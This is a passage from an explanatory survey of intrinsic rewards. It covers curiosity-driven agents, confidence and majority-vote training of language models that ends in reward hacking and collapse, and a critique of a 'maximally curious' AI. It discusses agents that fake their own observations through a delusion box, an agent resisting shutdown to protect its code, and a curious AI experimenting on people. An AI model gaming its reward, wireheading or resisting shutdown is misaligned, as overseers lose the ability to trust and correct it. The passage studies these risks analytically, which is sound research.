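The weight β is high when the agent's situation is interesting compared with its recent experience, and low otherwise. The agent therefore first goes somewhere interesting and then tries things whose results it can't yet predict. This gave it a reason to find out what opening the chest would do. Without training on the task reward, the combined agent solved the key tasks more often than Plan2Explore. On the robot desk, it handled most of the objects more often than Plan2Explore, which mainly stretched the arm.

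The researchers normally gave GPT-4 a short description of the environment, which could also bring their own wishes into the reward. In a test on the robot desk, GPT-4 wrote the description itself from an image, and the agent interacted with the objects about as often as it did with the researchers' description. The reward in that test contained very little of the designers' own specification, but it still reflected a general human sense of what matters on a desk, which GPT-4 learned from text and images that people made.

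Curiosity rewards can also use a pretrained model's predictions rather than its judgments. In *What You Think is What You See* (2026), the agent is a vision-language model that writes a prediction of the next situation before it acts. Its curiosity reward grows with the mismatch between that prediction and what it then sees. The agents also received the task reward, so the experiment doesn't show how such a model would behave if trained on the curiosity reward alone.

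## Language models trained on their own confidence

When a language model learns mathematics by reinforcement learning, the usual reward is 1 if its final answer matches an answer key and 0 otherwise. Answer keys take a lot of human work. Yang, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision*, add that on the hardest tasks even experts may need a model's help to find the mistakes. Since 2025, researchers have therefore trained language models without answer keys, rewarding a model when it is confident in what it writes or when several of its answers to the same question agree.

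Zuo, Zhang and colleagues (2025) introduced the best-known version, majority voting, in *TTRL*. The model answers each problem many times, and every response that ends in the most common answer gets a reward of 1. They trained Alibaba's maths model Qwen2.5-Math-7B on the questions, without the answers, from AIME 2024, a US school competition. Its accuracy on those questions roughly tripled.

### The opposite of curiosity

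Researchers call both curiosity and confidence rewards intrinsic, although their effects are nearly opposite. A curiosity reward sends an agent towards uncertainty. A confidence reward is high when a language model assigns high probability to its own words, so training on it removes uncertainty. The two are not exact opposites because curiosity involves uncertainty about what the environment will do next, while confidence involves uncertainty about what the model itself will write.

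Li, Yuan and colleagues (2025), in *Know When to Explore*, note that some language-model training methods reward high confidence and others reward low confidence. Their own method rewards low confidence on problems the model usually fails and high confidence on those it usually solves. It beat standard training by 2.9 points on AIME 2024, but it needs an answer key to tell the two kinds of problem apart, so it doesn't train on intrinsic reward alone.

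The main study of training without an answer key, *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?* (He, Zuo and colleagues, 2026), compares five rewards. RLVR stands for reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, the usual method, which uses an answer key. A language model writes in tokens, which are words or parts of words, and at each step it assigns a probability to every possible next token.

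| Reward | What earns a high reward |
|---|---|
| Majority vote | A final answer that matches the most common one in the group |
| Self-certainty | Next-token probabilities far from uniform, on average |
| Token-level entropy | Next-token probabilities with little randomness, on average |
| Trajectory-level entropy | A high average log-probability for the tokens written |
| Probability | A high product of the probabilities of all the tokens written |

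### How a vote feeds on itself

Let p be the probability that the model gives its most common answer. The analysis by He and colleagues assumes that each round of training maximises the average reward minus a penalty for changing the policy. The penalty is β times the KL divergence, a measure of how far the new probabilities are from the current ones. If the new probability of the common answer is p′, the quantity to maximise is

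p′ − β[p′ ln(p′/p) + (1 − p′) ln((1 − p′)/(1 − p))]

Setting the derivative to zero gives

p′/(1 − p′) = e^(1/β) × p/(1 − p)

Each round therefore multiplies the odds of the common answer by e^(1/β). Solving for p′ gives

p′ = p·e^(1/β) / (p·e^(1/β) + 1 − p)

If p is 0.4 and β is 1, the top of the fraction is 0.4 × 2.718 = 1.087, and p′ is 1.087 ÷ 1.687, or about 0.64. The correct answer appears nowhere in this calculation, so the same update can help or harm. Suppose that in one problem the common answer is right, and in another it is wrong and the right answer starts in second place at 30%:

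| Round | Accuracy if the common answer is right | Accuracy if it is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 40% | 30% |
| 1 | 64% | 18% |
| 2 | 83% | 8% |
| 3 | 93% | 3% |

He and colleagues prove that p converges to 1 if the most common answer stays the same throughout training and every update covers at least some fixed fraction of the distance to the ideal p′. The remaining probability, 1 − p, then shrinks geometrically. If every update reaches the ideal, it is eventually multiplied by e^(−1/β) each round, which is about 0.37 when β is 1. The model ends up always giving the answer it gave most often at the start, which the researchers call sharpening. They sketch a similar argument for most of the confidence rewards, but it doesn't cover self-certainty.

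The first assumption depends on the size of the vote. To test it, the researchers trained on each of four problems separately, with 1,024 responses per vote. The same answer stayed the most common throughout each run, and its share rose from between 7% and 15% to about 99% in 50 steps. But their main experiments used only eight responses per vote. An answer with a probability of 7% is missing from more than half of such groups, so another answer could win the early votes and then take over. *The Race Is Decided Early!* (2026) likewise describes majority-vote training as a race between the leading answers.

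In the theorem, the penalty is measured from the current policy, which changes every round. A penalty for moving away from the original model would stop the process early. With β at 1, the common answer in the example would settle at 64%. In practice, researchers use far smaller penalties. He et al. tried a β of 0.005, which delayed collapse by only about 40 steps. By the same formula, that value lets the odds grow by a factor of e^200. Their default runs had no penalty at all, so the theorem explains the direction of training better than its speed.

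### Rising reward, falling accuracy

For the main experiment, He and colleagues trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base, a small Alibaba model with 1.7 billion parameters, on about 17,000 maths problems. One copy learned from majority votes and another from the true answers. They tested the models on three sets of competition problems, with 32 attempts at each problem.

At first, the model trained on votes did as well as the model trained on true answers, or better. Then its accuracy fell while its reward kept rising. Its responses increasingly agreed with one another, but the shared answers were increasingly wrong. This is a clear case of reward hacking, since the reward measured only agreement.

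The researchers could not prevent the collapse by tuning the training settings. With 32 responses per vote, the model collapsed within 180 steps, and with 16 it collapsed within 220, while runs with eight or fewer stayed stable for a full pass through the data. A larger vote identifies the common answer more reliably, but it also strengthens that answer faster. When the researchers combined all the most stable settings and trained for longer, the model still collapsed at around 1,000 steps, or about four passes.

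They conclude that collapse is inevitable, which slightly overstates their results, because in some tuning runs self-certainty neither collapsed nor improved the model much. That stability doesn't seem to carry over to other models. In *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026), self-certainty collapsed after about 200 steps even on a specialised maths model that stayed stable under majority voting.

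The probability reward multiplies the probabilities of all the tokens in a response, so every extra token lowers it. If each token has a probability of 0.9, a response of ten tokens receives a reward of 0.35 and one of 100 tokens receives 0.00003. The model therefore learned to write answers that were too short.

The two entropy rewards average over tokens, which removes the penalty on length but lets the model raise its average by adding predictable text. Suppose a response has 100 tokens, each with a probability of 0.9, so its average log-probability is −0.105. Adding 300 tokens of repetition, each with a probability of 0.99, raises the average to −0.034. The model learned to pad its responses with repeated text.

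To see what training does within a single problem, He and colleagues trained a separate copy of the model on each of 25 problems, for 100 passes each, using the trajectory-level entropy reward instead of majority voting. In 22 cases, training only strengthened the model's first preference, right or wrong. In the other three, the model's default answer changed, twice from wrong to right and once from right to wrong. In the two that improved, the sampled response with the highest reward was usually right.

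### Which models last longest

Some models collapse much sooner than others. Meta's Llama 3.1 8B failed by step 40 under majority voting. *When and Why Does Unsupervised RL Succeed in Mathematical Reasoning?* (2026) also reports that this model collapsed immediately under every unsupervised reward tested, while stronger models improved first and collapsed later. Larger size didn't protect models in the comparisons by He and colleagues, where a Qwen3 model with 4 billion parameters collapsed sooner than the one with 1.7 billion. None of these studies trained a model anywhere near the size of the leading ones.

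He et al. use the collapse as a test for choosing a model. They record the training step at which fewer than 1% of the rewards agree with the true answers. Across seven models, those that took longer to collapse also gained more from ordinary training with an answer key, and the test used 5.6 times fewer tokens than that training. The test as defined needs an answer key, although the researchers say it doesn't, because detecting the collapse requires comparing the rewards with the true answers.

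### Why small training sets are safer

Collapse also depends on the number of training problems. He and colleagues found that, in runs of 600 steps, majority-vote training stayed stable with 32 or 128 problems and led to reward hacking with 512 or more. The 32-problem runs never collapsed across three repeats, and the 512-problem runs always did. Training on the 40 questions of a single competition also improved the model without a collapse.

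The small runs still reached near-total agreement. With 32 problems, the majority-vote reward rose to almost 1 while accuracy on those problems stayed high. Developers therefore can't tell from a reward close to 1 alone whether a run is harmless or ruined.

Training on wrong majority votes did little damage when the training set was small. The researchers picked 32 problems on which the model's most common answer was wrong. After 100 training steps, the majority vote was still wrong on all 32, yet the model had improved on two competitions it hadn't trained on. In another test, they trained the model on six problems, one at a time, where the highest-reward response was mostly wrong. The model went from wrong to right on two problems it had never seen.

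Sharpening within each problem can't explain such gains, or why trained models' single answers are more accurate than their majority votes were before training. Before majority-vote training, the most common of 1,024 answers from Qwen2.5-Math-7B was right 50.8% of the time on AIME 2024. After training on the same questions, a single answer was right 68.1% of the time. Something the model learned on one problem must have helped it on others.

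He and colleagues suggest that a small set changes the model only locally. Ding (2026), in *Collective Dynamics of Self-Reinforcement*, offers a more exact explanation, based on a simplified model with N problems that each have two possible answers, plus and minus. The preference on problem i is

zᵢ = uᵢ + λv

The term uᵢ affects only problem i, while v shifts all the problems towards the same answer. A positive z favours plus. Each uᵢ receives only 1/N of the training signal, while v receives the signal from every problem.

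Suppose v moves slightly towards plus by chance. While most problems are undecided, this changes some votes, which moves v further in the same direction. Problems whose answers are already firm are less affected. With more problems, each answer takes longer to become firm, so v has more time to grow. The number of problems at which collapse begins is roughly proportional to 1/λ², so doubling λ, the influence of v, cuts this threshold to about a quarter. In one simulated setting, the threshold was 536 problems. When the number of problems was well above that, they all ended with the same answer and accuracy fell to chance.

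Ding then trained a small neural network to judge which of two groups of digits had the larger sum. A version built without the shared push never collapsed, and adding the push back made it collapse. This is good evidence that the shared push causes collapse in small networks. However, measurements taken before training predicted collapse much less often than it happened.

### When wrong votes cancel

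Wilson, Huang and Huang (2026) argue in *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients* that looking at one problem at a time is a misleading way to understand early training. A language model learns from a batch of problems at once, and a problem's own contribution accounts for less than 1% of the change in the model's output on that problem. A wrong vote therefore matters mainly if the errors on many problems push the model in the same direction.

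The simplest case is random error. If each true reward of 0 or 1 flips with probability ε, the average update keeps its direction and shrinks by a factor of 1 − 2ε, so flipping 30% of the rewards leaves it 40% as large. Wilson and colleagues confirmed that flipping up to 30% of the rewards at random left the direction intact. When they flipped the same fraction by a shared rule, taking reward from the longest correct responses and giving it to the shortest incorrect ones, the update lost that direction.

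Errors from majority votes looked random. In five models, after the researchers corrected for sampling noise, the update from votes pointed in the same direction as the update from true answers. In one batch, the majority was wrong on 76 problems, but the vote-based update still made the right answer more likely on 82% of them.

The comparison leaves out some of the most worrying cases. Wilson and colleagues could use only 164 of the 256 problems in that batch, because true answers give no update on a problem when the responses are all right or all wrong. When they are all wrong, a vote can still reinforce one of the wrong answers. The researchers also found that training on true answers gave better results in the end.

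These results can be reconciled with the collapse. Mistakes specific to single problems cancel out, which explains the early gains and the help on unseen problems. Ding shows that errors of another kind, which push the model towards one answer for every problem, grow with the number of problems. No one has closely followed the shift from gains to collapse in a full-sized language model, so this explanation remains a hypothesis.

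### Attempts to prevent the collapse

*Don't Peek at the Answer* (Ye, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) is the strongest challenge to the idea that collapse is inevitable. In their experiments, collapsing models came to give the same final answer across whole batches of problems, which they attribute to training that directly raises the probability of popular answer tokens. Their method still rewards a response according to how common its answer is, but it updates the model only on the reasoning before the answer, not on the answer's own tokens. It also has the model compare pairs of responses, and includes the resulting answers when counting how common each answer is.

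Training stayed stable on all three models they tested. These are the average scores on nine benchmarks of maths, code and general ability:

| Reward | Qwen3-1.7B | Llama 3.2 3B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| True answers | 35.55 | 31.53 | 43.90 |
| Majority vote | 32.64 | 30.92 | 41.42 |
| Answer tokens blocked | 35.19 | 31.21 | 43.25 |

For methods that collapsed, Ye and colleagues used the best saved copy of the model, as judged on problems with known answers. This gives majority voting an advantage in the comparison, so the new method's improvement is probably real. It is less clear whether the new method prevents collapse or only delays it. The reward is still higher for common answers, and the model could learn reasoning that leads to one of them regardless of the question. The most stable runs by He and colleagues also lasted for hundreds of steps before they failed.

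Another approach gives a bonus for rare answers, which brings back some of the older kind of intrinsic reward. Hwang and Hwang (2026), in *When Does Exploration Prevent Collapse?*, calculate how large the bonus has to be to prevent collapse. If the bonus is added to the vote reward before rewards are rescaled within each group, its weight has to exceed 1/ln(G − 1), where G is the number of responses in the group. For a group of 16, that is about 0.37. Raising the sampling temperature, which makes responses more random, changes only how fast the collapse happens.

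Hwang and Hwang tested the bonus on 500 maths problems, where it prevented collapse. With the bonus, the model was more likely to get at least one of 32 attempts right, but less accurate on a single attempt. Hwang and Hwang also prove that exploration which treats all answers alike can't correct a wrong majority, because it doesn't change how the answers rank, so something else has to pick out the right one.

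### Confidence in computer code

Majority voting works for maths because correct solutions usually end in the same short answer. Correct programs, however, can look completely different, so there is no simple way to count votes. Jin, Zhao and colleagues (2026) therefore tested four confidence rewards in *When Do Intrinsic Rewards Work for Code Reasoning?* and compared them with ordinary training, in which the model is rewarded when its programs pass tests. They used a model with 1.5 billion parameters and 6,753 programming problems.

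The pattern was much the same as in maths. With the token-level entropy reward, the model solved 16.6% of the benchmark problems at step 30, more than the 15.4% that test-based training reached at step 100. Every confidence reward then levelled off or declined, and self-certainty fell to 9.3% by step 200. By step 100, the models had changed in other ways too:

| At step 100 | Confidence rewards | Tests |
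|---|---|---|
| Average length of a response, in tokens | 731 to 1,049 | About 5,300 |
| Randomness of the text (trajectory entropy) | 0.10 to 0.21 | 0.92 |
| Share of repeated text | 0.017 to 0.030 | 0.002 |

The responses had started at about 7,300 tokens. All four rewards are averages, so none of them penalises length directly. Two of them had led to padding in the maths experiments. How a model exploits a reward evidently depends on more than the reward's formula.

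Jin and colleagues also found that after training on self-certainty, the model was more confident in both good and bad programs, and the gap in confidence between them was smaller than in the model trained on tests. Training had weakened the link between confidence and correctness that the reward relied on.

A small training set helped less than it had in maths. With 279 benchmark problems, the decline was slower, but responses still shortened sharply at around step 70. This shows that training on a small set can't be assumed safe in general, though it doesn't directly contradict the earlier result, because 279 lies between the sizes that proved safe and unsafe for maths, and the rewards were different.

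The researchers then tried using confidence only as a warm-up. After 50 steps of training on self-certainty and 40 steps of test-based training, a model reached 15.1%, about the same as test-based training from scratch. With 105 steps of self-certainty instead of 50, it reached only 12.0%. The damage wasn't always lasting, though. A model that had spent 105 steps on token-level entropy recovered to 14.8%. A short warm-up could reduce the number of tests developers need, but they would still have to know when to end it.

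### Checks from outside the model

Many problems are hard to solve but easy to check. A computer can run a program against tests, or verify a formal proof, without being given the solution in advance. He and colleagues argue that such checks are a better basis for long training than the model's confidence, because a proof checker doesn't become less reliable as the model changes.

The experiment used Countdown, a puzzle in which the player combines given numbers to reach a target. The model wrote a solution and then, given a separate prompt, judged whether it was correct, and this judgement was the reward. Accuracy rose well above the level achieved with the trajectory-level entropy reward. Around step 200, the rewards became less accurate as the model began to exploit the judge, but they later recovered while true performance kept rising.

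This experiment is weaker evidence for outside checks than the argument suggests, because the judge was the language model itself rather than a calculator. The accuracy of the rewards settled somewhat above 50%, and the base model learned with only one of the two judging prompts. A version already trained to follow instructions learned with both prompts and improved from just over 60% to more than 80%.

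Replacing the judge with a calculator would remove arithmetic errors but not errors in specifying the task. If the target is 24, a program that only calculates the value of an expression will accept "24" as a solution. Both judging prompts therefore require the model to use each given number exactly once. A person had to think of that rule, and an exact checker enforces only the rules it is given.

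## Would a purely curious AI be safe?

The curious agents in Atari games and mazes could do little harm. In July 2023 Elon Musk, who was launching the AI company xAI, proposed curiosity as a safeguard for AI that is more capable than people. He wanted xAI's models to be "maximally curious", and expected such an AI to be on humanity's side because "humanity is just much more interesting than not humanity" (Fortune, 2023). According to TechCentral, curiosity would replace explicitly programmed morality, and Musk called it the best idea for AI safety that he could come up with.

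Scott Alexander's *Contra The xAI Alignment Plan* (Astral Codex Ten, 2023) quotes Musk's objections to programming morality into an AI. Musk argues that someone would have to decide whose morality to use, and that an AI that had learned what is good might flip and pursue the opposite.

### What the company aims for in 2026

SpaceX acquired xAI in February 2026, according to SpaceX's *Amendment No. 2 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026). SpaceX's mission statement, as quoted by Fortune (2026), still includes the aim of understanding the universe, but curiosity is less prominent in the company's materials. In its stock-market filing, SpaceX describes its chatbot, Grok, as "truth-seeking", which it defines as the pursuit of what is objectively true, based on evidence and logic. SpaceXAI's web page *Understand the Universe* gives the mission as building AI tools for researchers and doesn't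 mention curiosity.

Musk still makes the original argument. In a February 2026 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, he said that an AI trying to understand the universe would want to see how humanity develops. In August he described another source of human values, telling SpaceX employees that Grok would learn from their work, inherit their ideas and beliefs, and be in a sense their child (*Elon Musk Tells SpaceX Staff Grok Will Be Trained On Their Work*, Free Press Journal, 2026).

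Truth-seeking differs from curiosity, since a chatbot can answer accurately without seeking out information. Accuracy also doesn't determine what a system will do with its knowledge. Patel pointed out that physicists in Nazi Germany and the Soviet Union were good at finding truths about physics. Musk replied that they couldn't escape the systems they were in. That may excuse the physicists, but it doesn't explain why an AI that is good at physics would care about people.

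Grok is not a case of intrinsic-only training, and Musk has offered no formula for curiosity in these statements. The proposal is about what an advanced AI should value. It has roughly three steps:

1. Training produces a system that values learning about the universe above everything else.
2. People are more interesting to that system than their absence.
3. The system therefore keeps people alive and treats them well.

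### Getting curiosity into the system

Alexander doubts that anyone could train an AI to be purely curious. Reinforcement learning rewards behaviour, and many different goals can produce the same behaviour. Suppose a developer rewards an AI whenever it acts curiously, and it goes on to uncover Mayan cities in Guatemala and send probes to Neptune's moons. It might have learned to value exploration as people understand it, or to maximise its knowledge of where every atom in the solar system is. In the second case, a powerful enough version could empty the solar system to make that knowledge simple. An AI that was curious only about things that already exist might stop people having children because children would complicate what it had to know.

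Alexander also suspects that, for most formal definitions of curiosity, something people would find very dull, such as random noise, satisfies the definition better than people do. The noisy-TV problem supports this. A better formula for the reward can remove the attraction to noise, but the system could still learn a different goal that happened to earn the same reward during training.

Every AI developer has this problem, as Alexander says. He thinks curiosity makes it harder to solve, because an AI that follows instructions is already useful in offices and gives developers practice before the stakes rise. The owner of an obedient AI can also tell it to be curious and then tell it to stop, whereas a purely curious AI would have no particular reason to stop when asked.

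Musk replied to Patel that he was talking about probabilities, and that trying to build in the right aim is better than not trying. He also wants tools that trace a model's mistakes back to the part of training that caused them. Such tools would help with any goal, so they aren't a reason to choose curiosity over obedience. Musk's worry about flipped morality isn't a reason either. Alexander found little evidence that such flips happen, and if they did, a curious AI could flip into one that preferred boring things.

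### More interesting than what?

Musk usually compares people with rocks, and people are easily the more interesting of the two. At the 2023 launch, CMSWire reported, he compared humanity with all the planets, moons and asteroids of the solar system. But a system that maximises what it learns would compare people with everything else it could do with the same matter and energy. This is Zvi Mowshowitz's main complaint in *On Dwarkesh Patel's 2026 Podcast With Elon Musk*. Alexander asks whether intelligent lizard-people might be more interesting than humans, at least after a thousand years of studying humans.

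Musk gave Patel a better argument than the one about rocks. He said that getting rid of humanity would free only enough resources for a tiny increase in the number of similar robots, and would destroy the information that humanity contains. This argument requires people to be more interesting than whatever could replace them on the small share of resources they use, but not to be the most interesting thing in the universe.

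Mowshowitz answers that an AI that cared about variety could simply make its robots different from one another. The AI's interest in people could also fade. Suppose, with invented numbers, that studying people yields 100 units of knowledge in the first century and half as much in each century after that, while some other use of the Earth would yield 5 units every century. Studying people yields more for the first five centuries, but in the sixth it yields only about 3 units, and the system would learn more by replacing them.

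Human society keeps changing, so the reward from observing it might not fall like that. But an AI rewarded for prediction error could get its reward from static, which takes far fewer resources to maintain than a civilisation. Rewarding the AI for improving its predictions fixes this "noisy TV" problem. However, the AI would then stop getting reward from people once it had learned whatever is learnable about them, so it would have one less reason to keep them around indefinitely.

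Musk says that a curious AI would want to know where humanity will go. Mowshowitz also objects that the easiest way for the AI to be sure of the answer is to end humanity. This objection is strong if understanding means predicting everything correctly, but weaker if the AI values the process of learning, since a world without people would have less in it to learn.

### Keeping people well

Even if the AI kept people alive, it might treat them badly. Alexander writes that many scientists are curious about fruit flies, but the flies usually fare badly. A curious AI might make half of humanity flourish and the other half suffer as a control group. It might dissect a few thousand people to learn the general principles and then run simulations, which would probably take fewer resources than maintaining a free society. *More on Some of the Plans We Critiqued in the Book*, an online supplement to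 Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book, similarly argues that keeping people healthy, happy and free is not an especially efficient way to produce truths.

The best reply is that interference would spoil the data. Captive people behave differently from free ones, so an AI that wanted to know how free societies develop would have to leave some societies alone. That could protect people until the AI had its answer, but it would also give the AI a reason not to stop wars and epidemics, since those are part of how societies develop.

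Musk replied to Patel that people could exterminate chimpanzees but have set up reserves for them instead. Patel asked whether a reserve was the best outcome people could hope for. Musk answered that Grok would care about expanding human civilisation, and that he would remind it "that's your daddy". But gratitude to a parent and the sympathy that leads people to protect chimpanzees are different motives from curiosity. Curiosity has led people to experiment on chimpanzees. Alexander thinks understanding the universe is an admirable goal for an AI, as long as it isn't the whole safety plan.

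### The delusion box

Part of this dispute is about what a perfect learner would do, which theorists have studied with idealised agents. *Universal Knowledge-Seeking Agents* (Orseau, 2011) defined an agent that needs no teacher or outside reward and whose only goal is to explore its world as well as possible. *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents* (Ring and Orseau, 2011) then compared this agent with three others in a world where each could deceive itself.

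All four are variants of AIXI, a theoretical agent that no real computer can run. AIXI considers every computable environment consistent with its experience, gives more weight to those with shorter programs, and takes the action with the highest expected future value.

The delusion box is any device through which an agent can rewrite its own observations. At each step the agent picks a program d, and what it observes is

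o = d(s)

where s is the signal from the outside world. At first d passes the signal on unchanged. Ring and Orseau think a capable agent in the real world would probably find some equivalent, such as reprogramming the hardware that delivers its reward.

| Agent | What it values | What it does with the box |
|---|---|---|
| Reward-seeking | The reward in each observation | Shows itself the maximum reward |
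| Goal-seeking | Observations that indicate the goal is achieved | Shows itself those observations |
| Prediction-seeking | Correct predictions of the next observation | Shows itself something predictable |
| Knowledge-seeking | Ruling out possible environments | Mostly leaves the box alone |

The reward-seeking agent doesn't need to be certain that the box exists. Let P be its probability that the box exists, and let r be the average reward it expects without using it, on a scale from 0 to 1. Using the box is worth at least P. Not using it is worth at most Pr + (1 − P), which generously assumes a perfect reward if there is no box. The agent therefore uses the box, at the latest, once

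P > 1/(2 − r)

If r is 0.5, it does so when it is two-thirds sure.

The goal-seeking agent can choose the box at a much lower P, because the value of reaching its goal halves with every step of delay. If the real goal takes ten steps and the fake observations take three, the agent will use the box as soon as P exceeds 2³⁻¹⁰, or about 0.8%.

The prediction-seeking agent can set the box to show only zeros and predict every observation correctly, but it then stops observing the world. This is a purer form of Mowshowitz's objection, because an agent that values correct predictions does best when its observations are trivial to predict.

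The knowledge-seeking agent gains nothing from making the box show zeros, because it needs the world's signals to learn about the world. Its utility is −ρ, where ρ is the total prior weight of the environments that its experience hasn't ruled out. Suppose there are eight possible environments, each with a weight of 1/8. If four of them predict one result for an experiment and four predict another, running it cuts ρ from 1 to 1/2. Two more experiments that each halve the remaining set cut ρ to 1/8, leaving only the true environment. But if the agent tells the box to show zeros, all eight environments predict zeros, so seeing them rules out none and ρ doesn't change.

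That version of the agent suits worlds without randomness. In worlds with randomness, an agent that seeks entropy has the noisy-TV problem, as *On the Computability of Solomonoff Induction and Knowledge-Seeking* (2015) explains. In *AIXIjs* (2017), two such agents in a small grid stopped exploring and watched a source of noise beside the starting square.

A third agent in the same grid ignored it. That agent used a reward from Orseau, Lattimore and Hutter (2013), in *Universal Knowledge-Seeking Agents for Stochastic Environments*, which measures how much an observation changes the agent's beliefs:

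information gain = Σ w′ ln(w′/w)

Here w is the probability of an environment before the observation and w′ is its probability afterwards. Suppose the agent thinks a coin is equally likely to be fair or two-headed. If the coin lands tails, the agent knows it is fair and earns a reward of ln 2, about 0.69. Later flips are still unpredictable, but they don't change the agent's beliefs, so it earns no more reward.

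Like knowledge-seeking, the design proposed in *Wireheading, the Delusion Box and Model-Based Utility Functions* resists the delusion box. The agent values states of the world as represented in its model, rather than its observations directly, so it gains nothing by faking an observation, provided the model is accurate.

### An agent that can die

Ring and Orseau also let the environment alter or delete the agent's code. An ideal reward-seeking agent then behaves just like an agent whose only aim is to survive, because the box gives it full reward as long as its code stays intact. The knowledge-seeking agent also protects its code, because a damaged agent learns less, but survival alone doesn't achieve its goal.

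Ring and Orseau conclude that a knowledge-seeking agent may be the best design for a general AI. They mean that it does what its utility function was meant to make it do, which does not make it safe for people. An agent that protects its code so it can keep learning has a reason to resist being switched off. Musk drew the same connection when he told Patel that nobody can understand the universe without existing. He expected a curious AI to spread intelligence for that reason, but it is equally a reason to expect the AI to defend itself.

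### Trying everything

Exploration can also destroy the agent. *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent* (Cohen, Catt and Hutter, 2020) studies agents that seek an external reward but explore so thoroughly that they become asymptotically optimal in any computable environment. This means that the gap between an agent's expected return and the best return available from its current position shrinks to zero. Even an agent in an inescapable trap meets this standard, because nothing it could do from there would be any better.

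The theorem rests on these assumptions:

- The agent can't rule out any computable environment in advance, and the environment never restarts.
- Rewards lie between 0 and 1, and no course of action in the true environment leads to near-maximal reward forever. Cohen and colleagues call this the No Heaven assumption.
- The agent is asymptotically optimal in every computable environment, including those it isn't in.

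The proof shows that such an agent must try everything again and again. Suppose it has done something dangerous five times and never does it again. There is a computable environment that matches all its experience so far, but in which a sixth attempt would bring maximal reward forever. The agent would miss that reward, so it wouldn't be optimal in that environment. Since it can't tell which environment it is in, it has to make the sixth attempt, and the same reasoning applies to the seventh. This agent takes risks because one of them might bring reward, whereas the agents that played with skulls in Montezuma's Revenge were probably drawn by novelty.

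If each attempt has at least a 1% chance of destroying the agent, its chance of surviving 100 attempts is at most 0.99¹⁰⁰, or 37%, and its chance of surviving 500 is less than 1%. With endless attempts, destruction is certain. The agent can avoid this only if, after some point, no recognisable situation gives it a real chance of destroying itself. Cohen and colleagues call this incapacitation, because an advanced agent in the real world would have to lose much of its power before it could no longer harm itself.

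The theorem applies to any event that the agent's record of actions, observations and rewards could in principle reveal. Cohen and colleagues focus on the agent's own destruction, but "everyone dies" could also be such an event. If it is, either everyone dies or the agent stops having recurring chances to cause that.

A pure knowledge-seeker has no outside reward, so the theorem doesn't cover it directly. Orseau and colleagues report that their knowledge-seeking agent avoids actions that lead to inescapable traps. This makes sense, because a trap ends learning, but the agent can presumably avoid only the traps it has reason to expect. BayesExp and Inq, two of the reward-seeking agents the theorem does cover, explore in bursts by maximising information gain, as a knowledge-seeker does.

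Giving up the guarantee is one way to stay alive. AIXI isn't asymptotically optimal and may stop exploring. Cohen and colleagues give the example of an agent with a safe button that always pays 0.5 and a risky one that pays 0, unless it has switched at some unknown time to paying 1 forever. After the risky button fails at step 100, the agent gives only a 1 in 103 chance that it will ever pay. With a discount factor of 0.9, and returns scaled to lie between 0 and 1, another attempt is worth at most

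(102/103) × 0.45 + 1/103 ≈ 0.455

This is less than the 0.5 from the safe button, so the agent never tries again. It may miss a much larger reward, but stopping is the sensible choice given what it knows.

### A mentor for exploration

Cohen and colleagues propose an agent called Mentee, which leaves exploration to a mentor. It estimates how much it would learn if the mentor chose its actions for a while, and the higher the estimate, the more likely it is to hand over control. The rest of the time it maximises expected reward according to its current beliefs.

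Mentee starts with a finite amount to learn, so its probability of handing control to the mentor falls to zero. Cohen and colleagues prove that Mentee eventually performs at least as well as the mentor, as long as the mentor's way of acting is among the possibilities it considers and it doesn't plan ever further ahead. It can do better than the mentor.

They tested Mentee on a grid of 100 squares containing reward dispensers and inescapable traps. The mentor knew where the traps were and avoided them, but otherwise moved at random. Over 20 runs, Mentee handed control to the mentor on about 7% of steps and earned more reward on average than the mentor did. It also beat BayesExp, Inq and another asymptotically optimal agent, all of which explored until they fell into traps.

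Exploration under a mentor is only as safe as the mentor. Mentee can still destroy itself while pursuing reward if it generalises badly from what it has seen. Cohen and colleagues compare the arrangement to parenting, in which adults let a child risk a broken arm but not a broken neck. Musk's "parents" at SpaceX would supply training data beforehand rather than choose actions when the AI was unsure.

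Giving a purely curious AI a mentor would bring back the human judgement that Musk hoped to avoid programming, because someone would have to decide which experiments are too dangerous, and for whom.

### What depends on unlimited computation

Ring and Orseau used ideal agents to make their arguments exact, but a limited agent would also be drawn to the delusion box if it stumbled on it. The NetHack agent that hallucinated the Oracle found a similar shortcut by changing what the game displayed. The objections to Musk's argument also apply to limited agents, provided they are powerful enough to replace or confine people.

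The knowledge-seeker's resistance to the box is more fragile. An agent with unlimited computation can work out what its own program d will output, so the output teaches it nothing. A real agent could write a program that prints numbers it can't predict, such as a random-number generator. If its learning algorithm treated the resulting surprise as information about the world, the agent could use the box as a noisy TV, earning reward from random output. The resistance to noise in *AIXIjs* did hold up on an ordinary computer, but in a tiny grid where the agent could represent the possibilities well.

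Mentee's guarantee also assumes ideal reasoning over all computable environments. The version that did well on the grid used approximate planning and looked only six steps ahead, so its success is encouraging, but the guarantee doesn't apply to it.

The theorem on destruction applies to any agent that eventually performs well enough, whatever its computing power. The three known agents that Cohen and colleagues discuss meet that condition by reasoning over all computable environments, which no real system can do. A real system would probably not meet it. Such a system could rule out some possibilities and leave some things untried, in which case the theorem would not apply to it. The theorem also assumes unlimited time and doesn't estimate how soon the destruction would come. On the grid, though, approximate versions of these agents fell into traps during ordinary runs.

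## How the cases compare: what the proxy misses and what could correct it

Here are the eight cases side by side, with a short answer to each of the four questions:

| Case | What earns reward | Where the designers' wishes enter | How behaviour departs from them | How anyone can tell |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Curiosity in 54 environments | Badly predicted screens | Choice of features | Endless Pong rallies | Score and video |
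| Montezuma's Revenge | Unfamiliar screens | Treatment of "game over" | Useful habits fade | Score and rooms visited |
| Three Atari games and Minecraft | Surprise or novelty | Choice of measure | Varied but poor play | Scores and human play |
| Crafter | One of 24 intrinsic rewards | Task reward added later | Useful skills left undiscovered | Performance on later tasks |
| Rewards learned from people or scores | A reward model's output | Comparisons or past scores | Exploiting the model's errors | A hidden score |
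| Rewards from pretrained models | Events the model rates highly | The prompt | Waiting beside an unopened chest | Watching the agent play |
| Language models' confidence | Certainty or agreement | Choice of problems | Confident wrong answers | An answer key |
| A "maximally curious" AI | Learning about the universe | The meaning of "interesting" | Possible experiments on people | No agreed test |

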